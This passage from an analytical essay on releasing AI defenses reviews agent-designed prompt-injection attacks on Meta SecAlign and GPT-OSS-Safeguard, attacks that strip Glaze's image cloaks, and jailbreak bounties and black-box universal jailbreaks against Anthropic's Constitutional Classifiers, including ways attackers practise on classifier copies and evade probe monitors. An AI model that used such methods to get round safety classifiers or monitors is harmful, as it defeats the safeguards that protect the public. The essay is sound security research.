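The first version used only Claude Code. The later one added agents built on GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1, and Kimi did about as well as Claude. The existing attacks also improved, from at most 10% to nearly 50% on GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Those algorithms came from earlier papers, so their gains must come from better settings, more computation or some other change to the test, not from the new agents. An existing method that the researchers had tuned with Optuna achieved the 82% on Meta SecAlign.

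The revision makes the agents' contribution to the Meta SecAlign result look smaller. Their lead fell from 44 percentage points to 18, or nine of the 50 test cases. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard, it stayed at about 30 points or more. The revised figures reflect worse on the defenses, however, because a tester could have achieved most of the agents' success with published attacks and automatic tuning. The team urges researchers to tune existing attacks properly before claiming that a new one beats them. Developers should also tune existing attacks when they test a defense.

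The attacks' success against Meta SecAlign is a little surprising, because the agents had developed them on three unrelated models without adversarial training, and nobody adapted them to prompt injection. Only the algorithm carried over, so an attacker still has to run it on Meta SecAlign's own weights to find a working string. The attacks succeeded slightly less often on the smaller 8B model, at 92% for the algorithm from Kimi and 84% for the one from Claude.

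The attack that succeeded 100% of the time had the same easy one-word goal as some earlier tests. According to a summary of *Claudini*'s first version, the researchers had also compressed the 70B model's weights to four bits each, which may have made the model easier to attack. Meta SecAlign's developers had reached 47.3% with GCG on the same kind of test, so the gap may be partly due to the compression as well as the better algorithm.

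The 80% success rate on GPT-OSS-Safeguard measures how often the string fooled the classifier. An attacker who wants a dangerous answer from a product also has to get the main model to give one with the same string still attached to the request, so the success rate against a complete system would probably be lower.

These results qualify the advice to search for attacks in text. Nasr and colleagues called gradient attacks unreliable in 2025, when most people ran them with settings from the original papers. With better tuning and some recombination, gradient attacks force a fixed output very reliably, even on a model trained to resist prompt injection. For actions such as sending an email, the better evidence still comes from text searches, like the one that reached 96% on Meta SecAlign, but a tester with the weights can try both methods.

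### What cheap attacks do to the value and the risk of a release

Expert time used to limit how many defenses anyone could check, and rebuilding a defense could take up most of that time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, or about $280 for all 75 defenses at the higher price. Somebody can therefore test a released defense properly even if no specialist has taken an interest in it.

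This benefit goes mainly to releases that work. An agent can start testing right away if the code installs cleanly and comes with its weights, but it may use up its whole budget trying to run code from 2017. Developers who want this low-effort testing have more reason than before to follow the practical parts of the 2019 guide and to check every year or two that their code still runs.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that surviving attacks designed by agents should be the minimum requirement for any new defense, and that claims of robustness aren't credible otherwise. Their algorithms need gradients, so only someone with the weights can apply the test. A developer can run it in-house before publishing anything, and has little excuse not to if it costs a few dollars or even a few thousand. That weakens one argument for release, because outsiders are no longer needed to find the obvious flaws.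 But the developer still has a conflict of interest, because it chooses when to stop the agent and which runs to report, and the TAR results showed how much can depend on a rerun with another random seed.

Attackers get the same tools at the same price. Withholding a deployed defense's weights helps against attacks that need gradients or a great many queries, but does little against a competent search through text. The algorithms from *Claudini* can't run without the weights. The search by Nasr and colleagues can, and with a median of 37 queries on Meta SecAlign, it would be hard to notice. An attacker could open an ordinary account, work out the injection on their own copy of the assistant, and send only the finished text to the victim. A company has a much better chance of spotting RL-Hammer, which needs far more attempts.

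The risk is more concrete for a public safeguard classifier such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard. Panfilov and colleagues see limited potential for serious misuse of their work, partly because the attacks require access to the target's weights. But anyone can get this model's weights, so an attacker could prepare attack strings on a copy before using them against a company's product. The company would normally add its own written policy and might format the text differently, and either change could stop the strings from working. The researchers did not test how often strings still work after such changes.

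## Glaze, distributed as an application without source code

The developers of Glaze, a tool for visual artists, wanted to distribute it widely without making adaptive attacks easier, so they let artists download a finished program but kept its source code private. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) still undid much of the protection, mostly with image-processing tools that were already public. The team included Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many image-classifier defenses.

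### How Glaze changes a picture

Someone who wants to copy an artist's style can download a few of the artist's pictures and fine-tune a public image generator on them. The generator can make new pictures in that style on request, and artists fear losing commissions as a result. The paper *Glaze* (2023) proposes that artists add a small change, called a cloak, to each picture before posting it. A generator trained on cloaked pictures should learn the wrong style.

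The cloak works like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers, except that here the artist makes them. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion contains an encoder, which compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers. Glaze changes what the encoder produces:

1. It sorts 50 preset styles by their distance from the artist's own and picks one at random from those between the middle of the list and the three-quarter mark.
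2. An image model redraws the picture in that style.
3. Glaze adjusts the pixels of the original until the encoder gives it nearly the same numbers as the redrawn version.

The third step minimizes

‖*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *t*‖² + *α* · max(LPIPS(*x* + *δ*, *x*) − *p*, 0)

where *x* is the original picture, *δ* the cloak, *E* the encoder and *t* the encoding of the redrawn picture. LPIPS is an estimate of how different two pictures look to a person. If *p* is 0.05, a cloak that scores 0.04 costs nothing, and one that scores 0.07 adds 0.02*α* to the total. The limit is therefore soft, because Glaze can exceed it when the gain in the first term is large enough.

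### What the developers gave out

Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released Glaze in March 2023 as a free application that runs offline. In August 2023 the group added WebGlaze, a free web service for artists who work on phones or lack a suitable graphics card. WebGlaze is invitation-only. The group vets every request to check that the user is human and to keep out people who might abuse the tools, according to Ars Technica's *Tool preventing AI mimicry cracked; artists wonder what’s next*.

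The paper describes the method, so only the program's code and exact settings stayed private. The developers, who call themselves the Glaze Project, say on their website that Glaze is free but "not open source, so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", a version of the argument that secrecy delays attackers. They compare the cloak to an extra dimension of the picture that AI models detect and people don't see. This dimension differs from picture to picture, and they expect an attacker who doesn't know it to have trouble removing the cloak. They say that screenshots, compression and added noise all fail to remove it.

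The same site warns that Glaze is not a permanent solution and that a future algorithm could expose pictures it once protected.

### The user study

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1 and two rival tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, whose code is public. They assumed that every picture the forger can find is protected and that the forger controls the fine-tuning. Besides training directly on the protected pictures, they tried four ways of removing the protection:

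- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise to each picture.
- DiffPure adds noise and then has an image generator clean it up.
- Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then enlarges the picture with a model that fills in detail.
- IMPRESS++, the only white-box method, uses the generator's encoder to adjust the pictures, then steers the generator away from the false style and cleans its output.

Noisy Upscaling slightly changes an attack that Glaze's developers had already considered, in which a forger compresses a picture as a JPEG and then upscales it. The developers had claimed that Glaze protects against this. Hönig and colleagues found that the upscaler magnified the flaws left by compression. But the upscaler had been trained on pictures with random noise, and it has a setting for the amount of noise in the picture. When the team replaced the compression with random noise, the upscaler removed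 the noise along with most visible traces of the cloak.

The study covered ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, with 18 pictures each. For every combination of tool and method, the team generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple". Crowd workers compared each of these pictures with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five workers judged each pair, once for quality and once for style.

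The success rate is the share of votes for the forger's picture. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well. The table gives quality first and style second, averaged over the artists.

| What the forger did to the protected pictures | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% | 11.6% / 21.8% |
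| Gaussian noising | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 20.6% / 31.2% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 26.6% / 31.0% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 28.6% |
| Noisy Upscaling | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
| Best of the four for each picture | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

Adding noise alone did little against Glaze, as its developers had said. Noisy Upscaling closed more than half of the gap between the first row and 50%. Some protection remained, since workers still preferred the picture from unprotected art about 60% of the time, but a forger's copy only has to be good enough to sell.

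Hönig and colleagues conclude from the last row that a forger who tries all four methods can match or beat imitation from unprotected art. That row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same workers' votes were used both to choose the best method and to score it. If someone flips four fair coins ten times each and reports only the coin with the most heads, that coin will show 66% heads on average. A forger can also pick the best of several pictures by eye, but 50% is no longer the right benchmark once the best result has been selected.

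Careless voting could also have distorted the results. Random clicks produce a success rate of 50%, the same as a perfect attack, and answers in the team's pilot study were barely better than random. For the main study, the team trained the workers and accepted only those who got at least 80% of the control questions right. The 9.0% success rate for untreated Mist pictures shows that the workers could see a protection's effect when it was strong.

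Glaze's developers had used artists as judges. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' limits. Hönig's team argues that ordinary viewers matter too, since they are potential customers. Artists might still notice differences that crowd workers miss.

Protection varied widely between artists. Under Noisy Upscaling, the quality score for Glaze ranged from 12% for one contemporary artist to 56% for Edward Hopper and Alphonse Mucha. The contemporary artist's style was hard to imitate even from unprotected pictures. On average, the attack worked about equally well on historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). This matters because Glaze's developers had criticized IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, for having little effect on artists whose styles the generator hadn't already learned.

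### What the testers could and couldn't do without the code

The first row of the table surprised the team, because the forger in that row does not try to remove the cloak. In the developers' evaluation, imitation failed in 4% of cases without Glaze and succeeded in 6% with it. A judge with consistent standards could prefer the picture from cloaked art only in these two groups of cases, so the success rate should have been at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues measured 22.2% for quality and 30.8% for style.

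The outside researchers traced the gap to the fine-tuning script from the original evaluation, which they could do only because the developers sent it to them. The script used Stable Diffusion 1.5 instead of the 2.1 named in the paper, and it produced much worse imitations than their own, even from unprotected pictures. Part of Glaze's original success therefore seems to have come from testing it against a weak imitation method.

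The developers did not share the code of Glaze itself. Hönig and colleagues write in the main text that the developers "were unable to share" a codebase, but in the appendix they write that the developers refused a request for one with adjustable settings. Hönig and colleagues therefore ran the Windows application at its highest intensity and slowest rendering, without knowing what those options did internally.

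The lack of source code made the comparison between tools less exact. With Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, the team could limit the change to each pixel to 8/255. Glaze offers only three intensity levels and limits LPIPS instead. The researchers judged by eye that Glaze changed the pictures as much as the other tools or less. If Glaze did worse on a test, they couldn't tell whether its method was worse or its cloak was fainter. With the source, they could have raised the strength step by step to see whether any tolerable cloak survived the upscaler. However, artists also have only the application, so the study did test the strongest protection available to them.

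Keeping the source closed did not stop any of the attacks. A forger does not need to run Glaze, because the artist has already run it and posted the cloaked images online. Three of the four methods treat the cloak as unwanted noise and use no information about how Glaze made it. The fourth, IMPRESS++, needs a generator's weights, but those were public, and it did no better overall than the simpler methods.

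Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, which are open tools, allow a rough comparison with Glaze. Under Noisy Upscaling, Glaze's scores were 2 to 6 percentage points lower than theirs, which is slightly better for the artist, but with no attack Glaze gave the least protection of the three. The team couldn't match the strength of the changes the tools make to images, so neither result shows how much secrecy contributed.

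### The developers' reply

Hönig and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of all three tools before publishing. The Glaze Project replied publicly, thanking them for their rigorous testing and for disclosing the attack in advance. It confirmed that Noisy Upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, which was released after the user study. The same day, it released version 2.1, with short-term changes meant to resist the attack.

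Their main technical objection was that the attack destroys part of the art. The added noise makes the upscaler replace many pixels with estimates, so removing more of the cloak also removes more of the style the forger wants to copy. They expected flat, smooth pictures to be more vulnerable and textured ones to lose their style faster.

The study includes a partial check on this. For six artists, workers compared original, uncloaked pictures with the same pictures after Noisy Upscaling. They preferred the processed version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style. Two pictures per artist are too few to rule out serious damage to particular kinds of art, such as faces or heavy textures. But the developers had based their first examples on their own version of the attack. After Hönig's team shared its code, the developers corrected their test by adding results from that code, and acknowledged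 that it produced better pictures.

The developers also reported that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, but their evidence was sample pictures rather than success rates. Hönig and colleagues had tested version 2.0 on one consenting artist, a cartoonist, and found that Noisy Upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation. They acknowledge that version 2.1 targets their methods but report no test of it.

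### Whether imperfect protection helps

The developers disagreed more fundamentally with the paper about what artists should do with a tool that someone may break. They read the paper as claiming that imperfect protection is worse than none, and they compared Glaze to spam filters and antivirus programs, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. They argued that artists face harm every day and that most understand that protecting their work is a continuing effort. When a new attack appears, the developers will update Glaze and artists will cloak their pictures again.

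Hönig and colleagues argue that Glaze gives "a false sense of security" and can leave artists worse off if they post work they would otherwise have held back. This is a narrower claim than the one the developers attribute to them. The dispute therefore depends largely on what artists would do without Glaze. An illustrator who has to post a portfolio to find clients loses little by cloaking it, apart from some processing time and slight visible changes. A painter who would otherwise have shown her pictures only to buyers may lose a lot if she trusts Glaze and posts them. Neither side measured how many artists are in each position.

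The developers did warn people in general terms. Before the attack, Zhao described digital security to Scientific American as "always a cat-and-mouse game". But artists couldn't tell from that warning whether a particular picture was safe, and Hönig and colleagues point out that the tools gave them no way to check.

The antivirus comparison is also limited because an updated antivirus program protects the whole computer from then on, while an updated Glaze protects only the copies that an artist makes with it. Forgers and internet archives may keep the old copies. Carlini (2024), in *Why I attack*, calls a flaw in this kind of protection unpatchable and compares it to a break in a standard encryption method, which would expose every file already encrypted and shared. A forger can download cloaked pictures, wait months for somebody to publish an attack, and then train on them.

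Carlini wrote the essay after Zhao criticized him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. In it, he defends publishing the attack without waiting for a fix. He had given Zhao's group a draft to check for errors, but he saw no reason to allow the usual time for repairs, because with each day of delay more artists would post pictures with a broken protection.

This argument is strong for pictures that artists haven't posted yet. But publishing an attack also teaches it to forgers who didn't know it, which Carlini doesn't address, and no update can protect the pictures already online. The fact that nobody can patch those pictures is therefore a reason against publishing an attack as well as for it. The harm in this case was probably modest, because Noisy Upscaling used public tools and IMPRESS had already appeared in late 2023.

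The same fact makes early testing especially valuable. Hönig and colleagues note that their most successful methods used only techniques that existed before the protections were released. Entrants in an open contest before March 2023, like the one for the MNIST network, might have found the weakness before artists relied on Glaze. They would not necessarily have needed the source code, since a test version of the application and some cloaked pictures would have been enough for this attack.

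The two sides hardly argued about releasing Glaze's code. The developers gave their one-line reason for refusing, and didn't return to the subject in their reply to the study. Hönig and colleagues published their own attack code and recorded the refusal without calling for a release, although Carlini, a member of the team, had asked for such releases in the 2019 guide he helped write.

### LightShed and other later work

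Anyone who can download a protection tool can also use it to generate training data for an attack. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) ran protection tools on pictures they chose, which gave them as many protected examples as they wanted. They used these examples to train a model to recognize the pattern that a tool leaves, estimate it in a new picture and remove it. This attack doesn't require source code, because the attacker learns from the tool's outputs.

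The researchers tested LightShed on several protections, including Glaze and NightShade, a second tool from Zhao's group that is meant to disrupt a model trained on the pictures. LightShed recognized 99.98% of NightShade pictures and flagged no clean ones. These often-quoted figures measure detection of NightShade and don't show how well LightShed removes Glaze. They also found that a single model could recognize several kinds of protection, so an attacker may not have to train a new model for each tool.

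To prevent this kind of attack, the developers would have to limit who can run Glaze and how often, as they do with WebGlaze, which would conflict with their aim of helping as many artists as possible. By June 2025, people had downloaded Glaze and NightShade almost nine million times in total, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025). Foerster and her colleagues restrict their own work more than Hönig's team did. Researchers must request the LightShed code by email and may use it only for research.

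Attackers may soon not need a specialized tool. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can defeat protections of this type, and warns that the threat may grow as those models improve. The researchers disclosed their findings to the developers of the affected tools.

Other researchers have started to give artists the check that Hönig and colleagues found missing. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) describes a tool that runs one short trial protection on a picture, predicts which settings will work best, and warns the artist before they post it if none is likely to be strong enough. Protection varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs, and pictures that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with others. The paper does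 not establish which methods can withstand Noisy Upscaling.

Zhao's group has kept its release policy throughout. The web page that describes Glaze as free but not open source also discusses Noisy Upscaling and version 2.1. The Glaze Project (2025) was still handing out WebGlaze invitations in October 2025, when Zhao offered about 500 to people attending a panel at an art convention.

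## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, tested without public weights

People can at least run Glaze on their own computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its main defense against jailbreaks on its own servers, where outsiders can only send requests and read the replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the defense works. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions, and they have found serious flaws in most of them, usually after many hours of work.

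### From written rules to classifiers

The defense is meant to keep Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It targets universal jailbreaks, meaning strategies that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need such a jailbreak, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

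The team illustrates the argument with a simple probability model. It assumes that someone using an unguarded AI model has a 95% chance of completing each step of a project. With the classifiers in place, the team's assumptions about its most successful tester imply a 77% chance per step. The chance of completing a 50-step project then falls from 7.7% to about 0.0002%, but for a ten-step project it falls only from 60% to 7%. The probability model also assumes that nobody can correct a failed step by asking again, so it probably overstates the protection.

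The "constitution" in the name is a set of written rules that list permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page that accompanies the paper, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The team turns the rules into safeguard classifiers in four steps:

1. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful writes questions for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals.
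2. The team translates and rewords these examples, and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. It adds harmless questions from contractors and, for some versions, attacks written by a model.
4. It fine-tunes one language model on the inputs and another on the outputs.

The rules about permitted content matter as much as the prohibitions. Adding examples based on the permitted-content rules improved attack detection by over 40%, probably because the team could then set a stricter threshold without blocking more harmless requests.

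Users see Claude's reply as the model writes it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply once the estimate passes a threshold. Training minimizes

*L* = *λ* · *L*_text + Σₜ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ)

where *y* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, *p*ₜ is the estimate after *t* tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) penalizes estimates that are far from *y*. *L*_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps to prevent overfitting. During training, *p*ₜ gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far. If the estimates for four tokens are 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the last two count as 0.8. This matches how the system works in use, because it can't take back a decision to stop.

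When the output classifier cuts off a reply, the user still sees whatever Claude wrote before that point. In a test on 10,000 replies to attacks, 117 of the replies the classifier cut off had already revealed harmful information.

### What Anthropic published and withheld

The paper explains the method and the loss, and offers practical tips for building a similar system. It prints the full rules on chemical weapons and the instructions given to the input classifier. It leaves out the rules behind the version that outsiders attacked before publication, along with the code, training data and weights. It gives its only reason in a footnote, which says the team omitted certain details "to preserve system security".

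The paper doesn't discuss two further obstacles to a release. The training data contains harmful answers about weapons. The classifiers are also fine-tuned versions of Claude models, so anyone with their weights would have something very close to a Claude model.

Outsiders therefore know the design but have no copy of the trained system. Anthropic also described the architecture to participants in its first bounty, which fits Kerckhoffs's principle.

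### The first bounty and the public demonstration

Anthropic ran both tests with HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for finding security flaws.

| | Bounty before publication | Public demonstration, February 3–10, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | 405 people invited on the basis of experience, available time and ethical judgment; about 183 were active | Anyone; Anthropic counted 339 participants |
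| Task | Ten questions about all four kinds of weapon | Eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels |
| Feedback | For most of the program, one retry after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report; $95,000 paid in total | $10,000 for the first to pass all levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid in total |
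| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours over two months (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours over one week |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Four winners, one with a universal jailbreak |

In the bounty, a model graded each answer against a list of key points taken from an unguarded Claude's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded answers' average. On one question with 12 points, unguarded answers averaged 9.2, so five points were enough.

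None of the 85 valid reports passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. To pass, an answer needed half the detail an unguarded model gives. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report passed on more than five questions. This stricter result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because participants were paid at half the detail and had little reason to continue. The half-detail scores can overstate success, because many high-scoring answers were long and general. One got 8 of the 12 points although the participant had never mentioned the toxin in question.

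The version in the bounty also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product, so part of its resistance probably came from over-refusal. A later, more practical version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The attacks in that test were fixed in advance, so the result is weak evidence about adaptive attacks. The increase in refusals was small on average but large for chemists. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

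A programming error gave one participant in the bounty what looked like a universal jailbreak. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged a response. Anthropic doesn't count this as a failure of the classifiers, though an attacker could still have exploited it. Testers with only the weights would have missed the error, because it was in the software around the classifiers.

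The defense held for the first five days of the public demonstration, but four participants or teams passed all eight levels in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline. The other two didn't meet its definition because the attackers had to use different approaches for different questions.

Anthropic points out two ways the demonstration made attacks easier. Participants learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in a real product it could retrain them and investigate suspicious accounts. These are fair points, but a determined attacker could get some of the grader's feedback by comparing answers with published science.

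It isn't clear why the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak in a week when the bounty had not in two months. The demonstration covered a narrower subject, gave more feedback, was open to anyone and presumably used the version that refused far fewer requests, and any of these could explain the difference. The automated grader also made mistakes, but Anthropic estimates that they affected only 0.26% of submissions.

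### Later bounties

Anthropic has mostly returned to invited testers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that a May 2025 program was invite-only so that the company could respond quickly to submissions. On May 22, its participants moved to a new bounty on the classifiers guarding Claude Opus 4. In a continuing program, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks for universal jailbreaks of deployed systems and also aims to test whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

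*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports the results of bounties on four versions of the defense. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about weapons, for a maximum reward of $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the answers to more than five questions had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. In the table, a universal attack is one that met this standard on all eight.

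| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Refusals in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The original design looks weaker in the first row than it did in the public demonstration. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the announcement of the successor, mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation. The paper reports four against its own implementation of that design. The testers estimated that each took an average of 27 hours to find.

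### What changed in the successor

The original output classifier read Claude's reply without the user's request, so it could miss a reply that was harmful only in context. An exchange classifier, which reads both, cut the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per query by about half but used 50% more compute.

The two-stage cascade reduced the compute required. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger, more accurate one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

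The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the internal states that Claude computes anyway while writing its reply. The probe multiplies each number in those states by a learned weight and adds up the results:

*z*_probe = *W* · *ψ* + *b*

Here *ψ* is the list of numbers from all the model's layers, and the probe learns *W* and *b*. During training, the team averages *z* over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

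Some training conversations start innocently and become harmful later. Each training example has one label for the whole conversation, so an ordinary loss would train the probe to flag innocent openings too. The team therefore weights each position in proportion to exp(*z*). A position where *z* is −3 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one where *z* is 3, so the loss barely penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

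A probe costs almost nothing to run. For Gemma 3 27B, a public model that the team uses as an example, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights. In production, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 · *z*_probe + 0.45 · *z*_classifier

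In the team's tests, the mistakes the two made were more independent of each other than those of a pair of ordinary classifiers, so each could catch attacks that the other missed.

### How strong the evidence for the successor is

Anthropic claims that the production version uses less computing, refuses fewer harmless requests and resists attacks better than earlier versions. The evidence is clearest for computing. The production version adds about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original.

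The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. According to the announcement, the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper, and Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for the previous generation in normal use. Against that figure, the reduction is about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less often than the production version.

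The claim about robustness rests on testers finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the production version were as vulnerable per query as the two-stage cascade, testers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the last generation's rate, they would have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation crudely assumes that every query is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, but it shows that the counts are too small to rank the versions with confidence.

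Anthropic also changed the bounties for the last two versions, replacing four of the eight questions and paying less for attacks that worked on only some of them. The lower payments may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that worked on six or seven questions, which would still have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore decent evidence that a defense resists casual attackers, but weak evidence that it resists specialists. The production version received an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, less than half as much as in the original bounty.

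### What secret weights protected

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that it had found universal jailbreaks of Constitutional Classifiers using only black-box access. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met the standard of its bounty program. UK AISI told Anthropic before publishing, and Anthropic has since added countermeasures. UK AISI withheld its code and some details to keep the attack from spreading.

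Keeping a classifier's weights secret does not make it safe from a skilled attacker who can query it, though it may have made the work harder. The institute spent months on the research, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. Nobody outside Anthropic has attacked the same classifiers with access to the weights, so there is no way to tell how much of the difficulty came from secrecy and how much from the quality of the classifiers.

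The institute also worked from accounts that the company had agreed not to ban. It thinks an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated alarms, and it recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. These protections depend on attackers having to practice on the developer's servers, and a copy of the classifiers would let them practice elsewhere.

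### STACK and the use of a stand-in

Researchers who can't get the real system can build a similar one and attack that. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) did this in *STACK* for systems that combine a chat model with input and output classifiers. Most of the team worked at FAR.AI, a research organization, and UK AISI funded the project.

The companies' systems are proprietary, and few researchers had designed attacks against a model and its classifiers together. McKenzie and colleagues therefore built an open version inspired by Anthropic's. They also argue that a time-limited bounty can make a system look much more secure than it is, because it measures only what people find before the deadline.

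Their stand-in guards Qwen3-14B, a public chat model. They tried several public safeguard classifiers but got the best results from Gemma 2, an ordinary model, with a few worked examples in its prompt. It did better than ShieldGemma, a safeguard classifier trained from the same base model. They set the thresholds so that each system refused 15% of a set of harmless requests. That rate is too high for most products and favors the defender.

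The team measured attacks on ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible innocent use. The strongest ordinary attack had a 0% success rate against the Gemma 2 system. STACK, an attack designed for layered safeguards, reached 71%. That figure is for the best of four final versions, with up to 40 rewordings of each request, and assumes the attacker can see which component blocked a request.

The researchers also developed an attack on a simpler stand-in and transferred it to the Gemma 2 system, where it reached 33%. They present this as initial evidence that someone could prepare an attack without access to the target. But they did use some access, because they chose the final attack by checking which candidates worked on the target's individual components.

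Neither figure is strong evidence of how well Anthropic's classifiers resist attack. The transferred attack would not work on an output classifier that, like Anthropic's, reads a reply as the model writes it. The stand-in also relied on prompted classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues found that a small fine-tuned classifier resisted attacks better than a larger Claude model with 32 examples in its prompt. Anthropic could reasonably argue that its own system is stronger than the stand-in.

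McKenzie and colleagues also report finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 with the same general approach. This finding is more relevant to the real systems, but the main text covers it in one sentence and gives no success rates.

The successor would be even harder to imitate, because its probe reads Claude's internal states. An outsider can train a probe on a public model, but a white-box test of Anthropic's probe would require Claude's weights. Anthropic says internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output, but McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers got past monitors of this kind. Only Anthropic, or someone it gives access to, can run a white-box test to find out whether attackers could do the same on Claude.

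McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers keep three things from attackers:

- **Which component blocked a request.** Claude Opus 4's interface disclosed this, and users could work it out for GPT-5. Refusals should look the same whatever caused them, and every request should go through all the checks so that response times reveal nothing.
- **The safeguard classifiers and close relatives of them.** Developers should not publish the weights or let people query the classifiers separately.
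- **The ingredients.** A classifier trained on private data, or from a base model that isn't public, will differ more from anything an attacker can practice on.

The second recommendation conflicts with releasing a deployed classifier for outside testing. The team did, however, publish the code for its own stand-in, which does not protect any product.

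## Why developers withhold defenses, and whether the reasons hold

McKenzie and colleagues advise companies to keep their safeguard classifiers private so that attackers can't practice on copies. Other reasons for withholding a defense are its commercial value, the time needed for repairs, dangerous material in the training data, and the work of releasing it. Most of these reasons apply to only some of the parts a developer could publish, and several don't rule out letting selected outsiders test a defense that stays private.

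### Commercial value, repairs, hazardous data and upkeep

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The statement is about safety work in general, but the commercial reason clearly fits the Constitutional Classifiers, which are fine-tuned Claude models.

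The legal scholar Peter Swire argues in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006) that the incentive to disclose depends on two largely independent judgments, one about security and one about competition. A company might therefore keep a defense secret for business reasons even if publishing it would make users safer.

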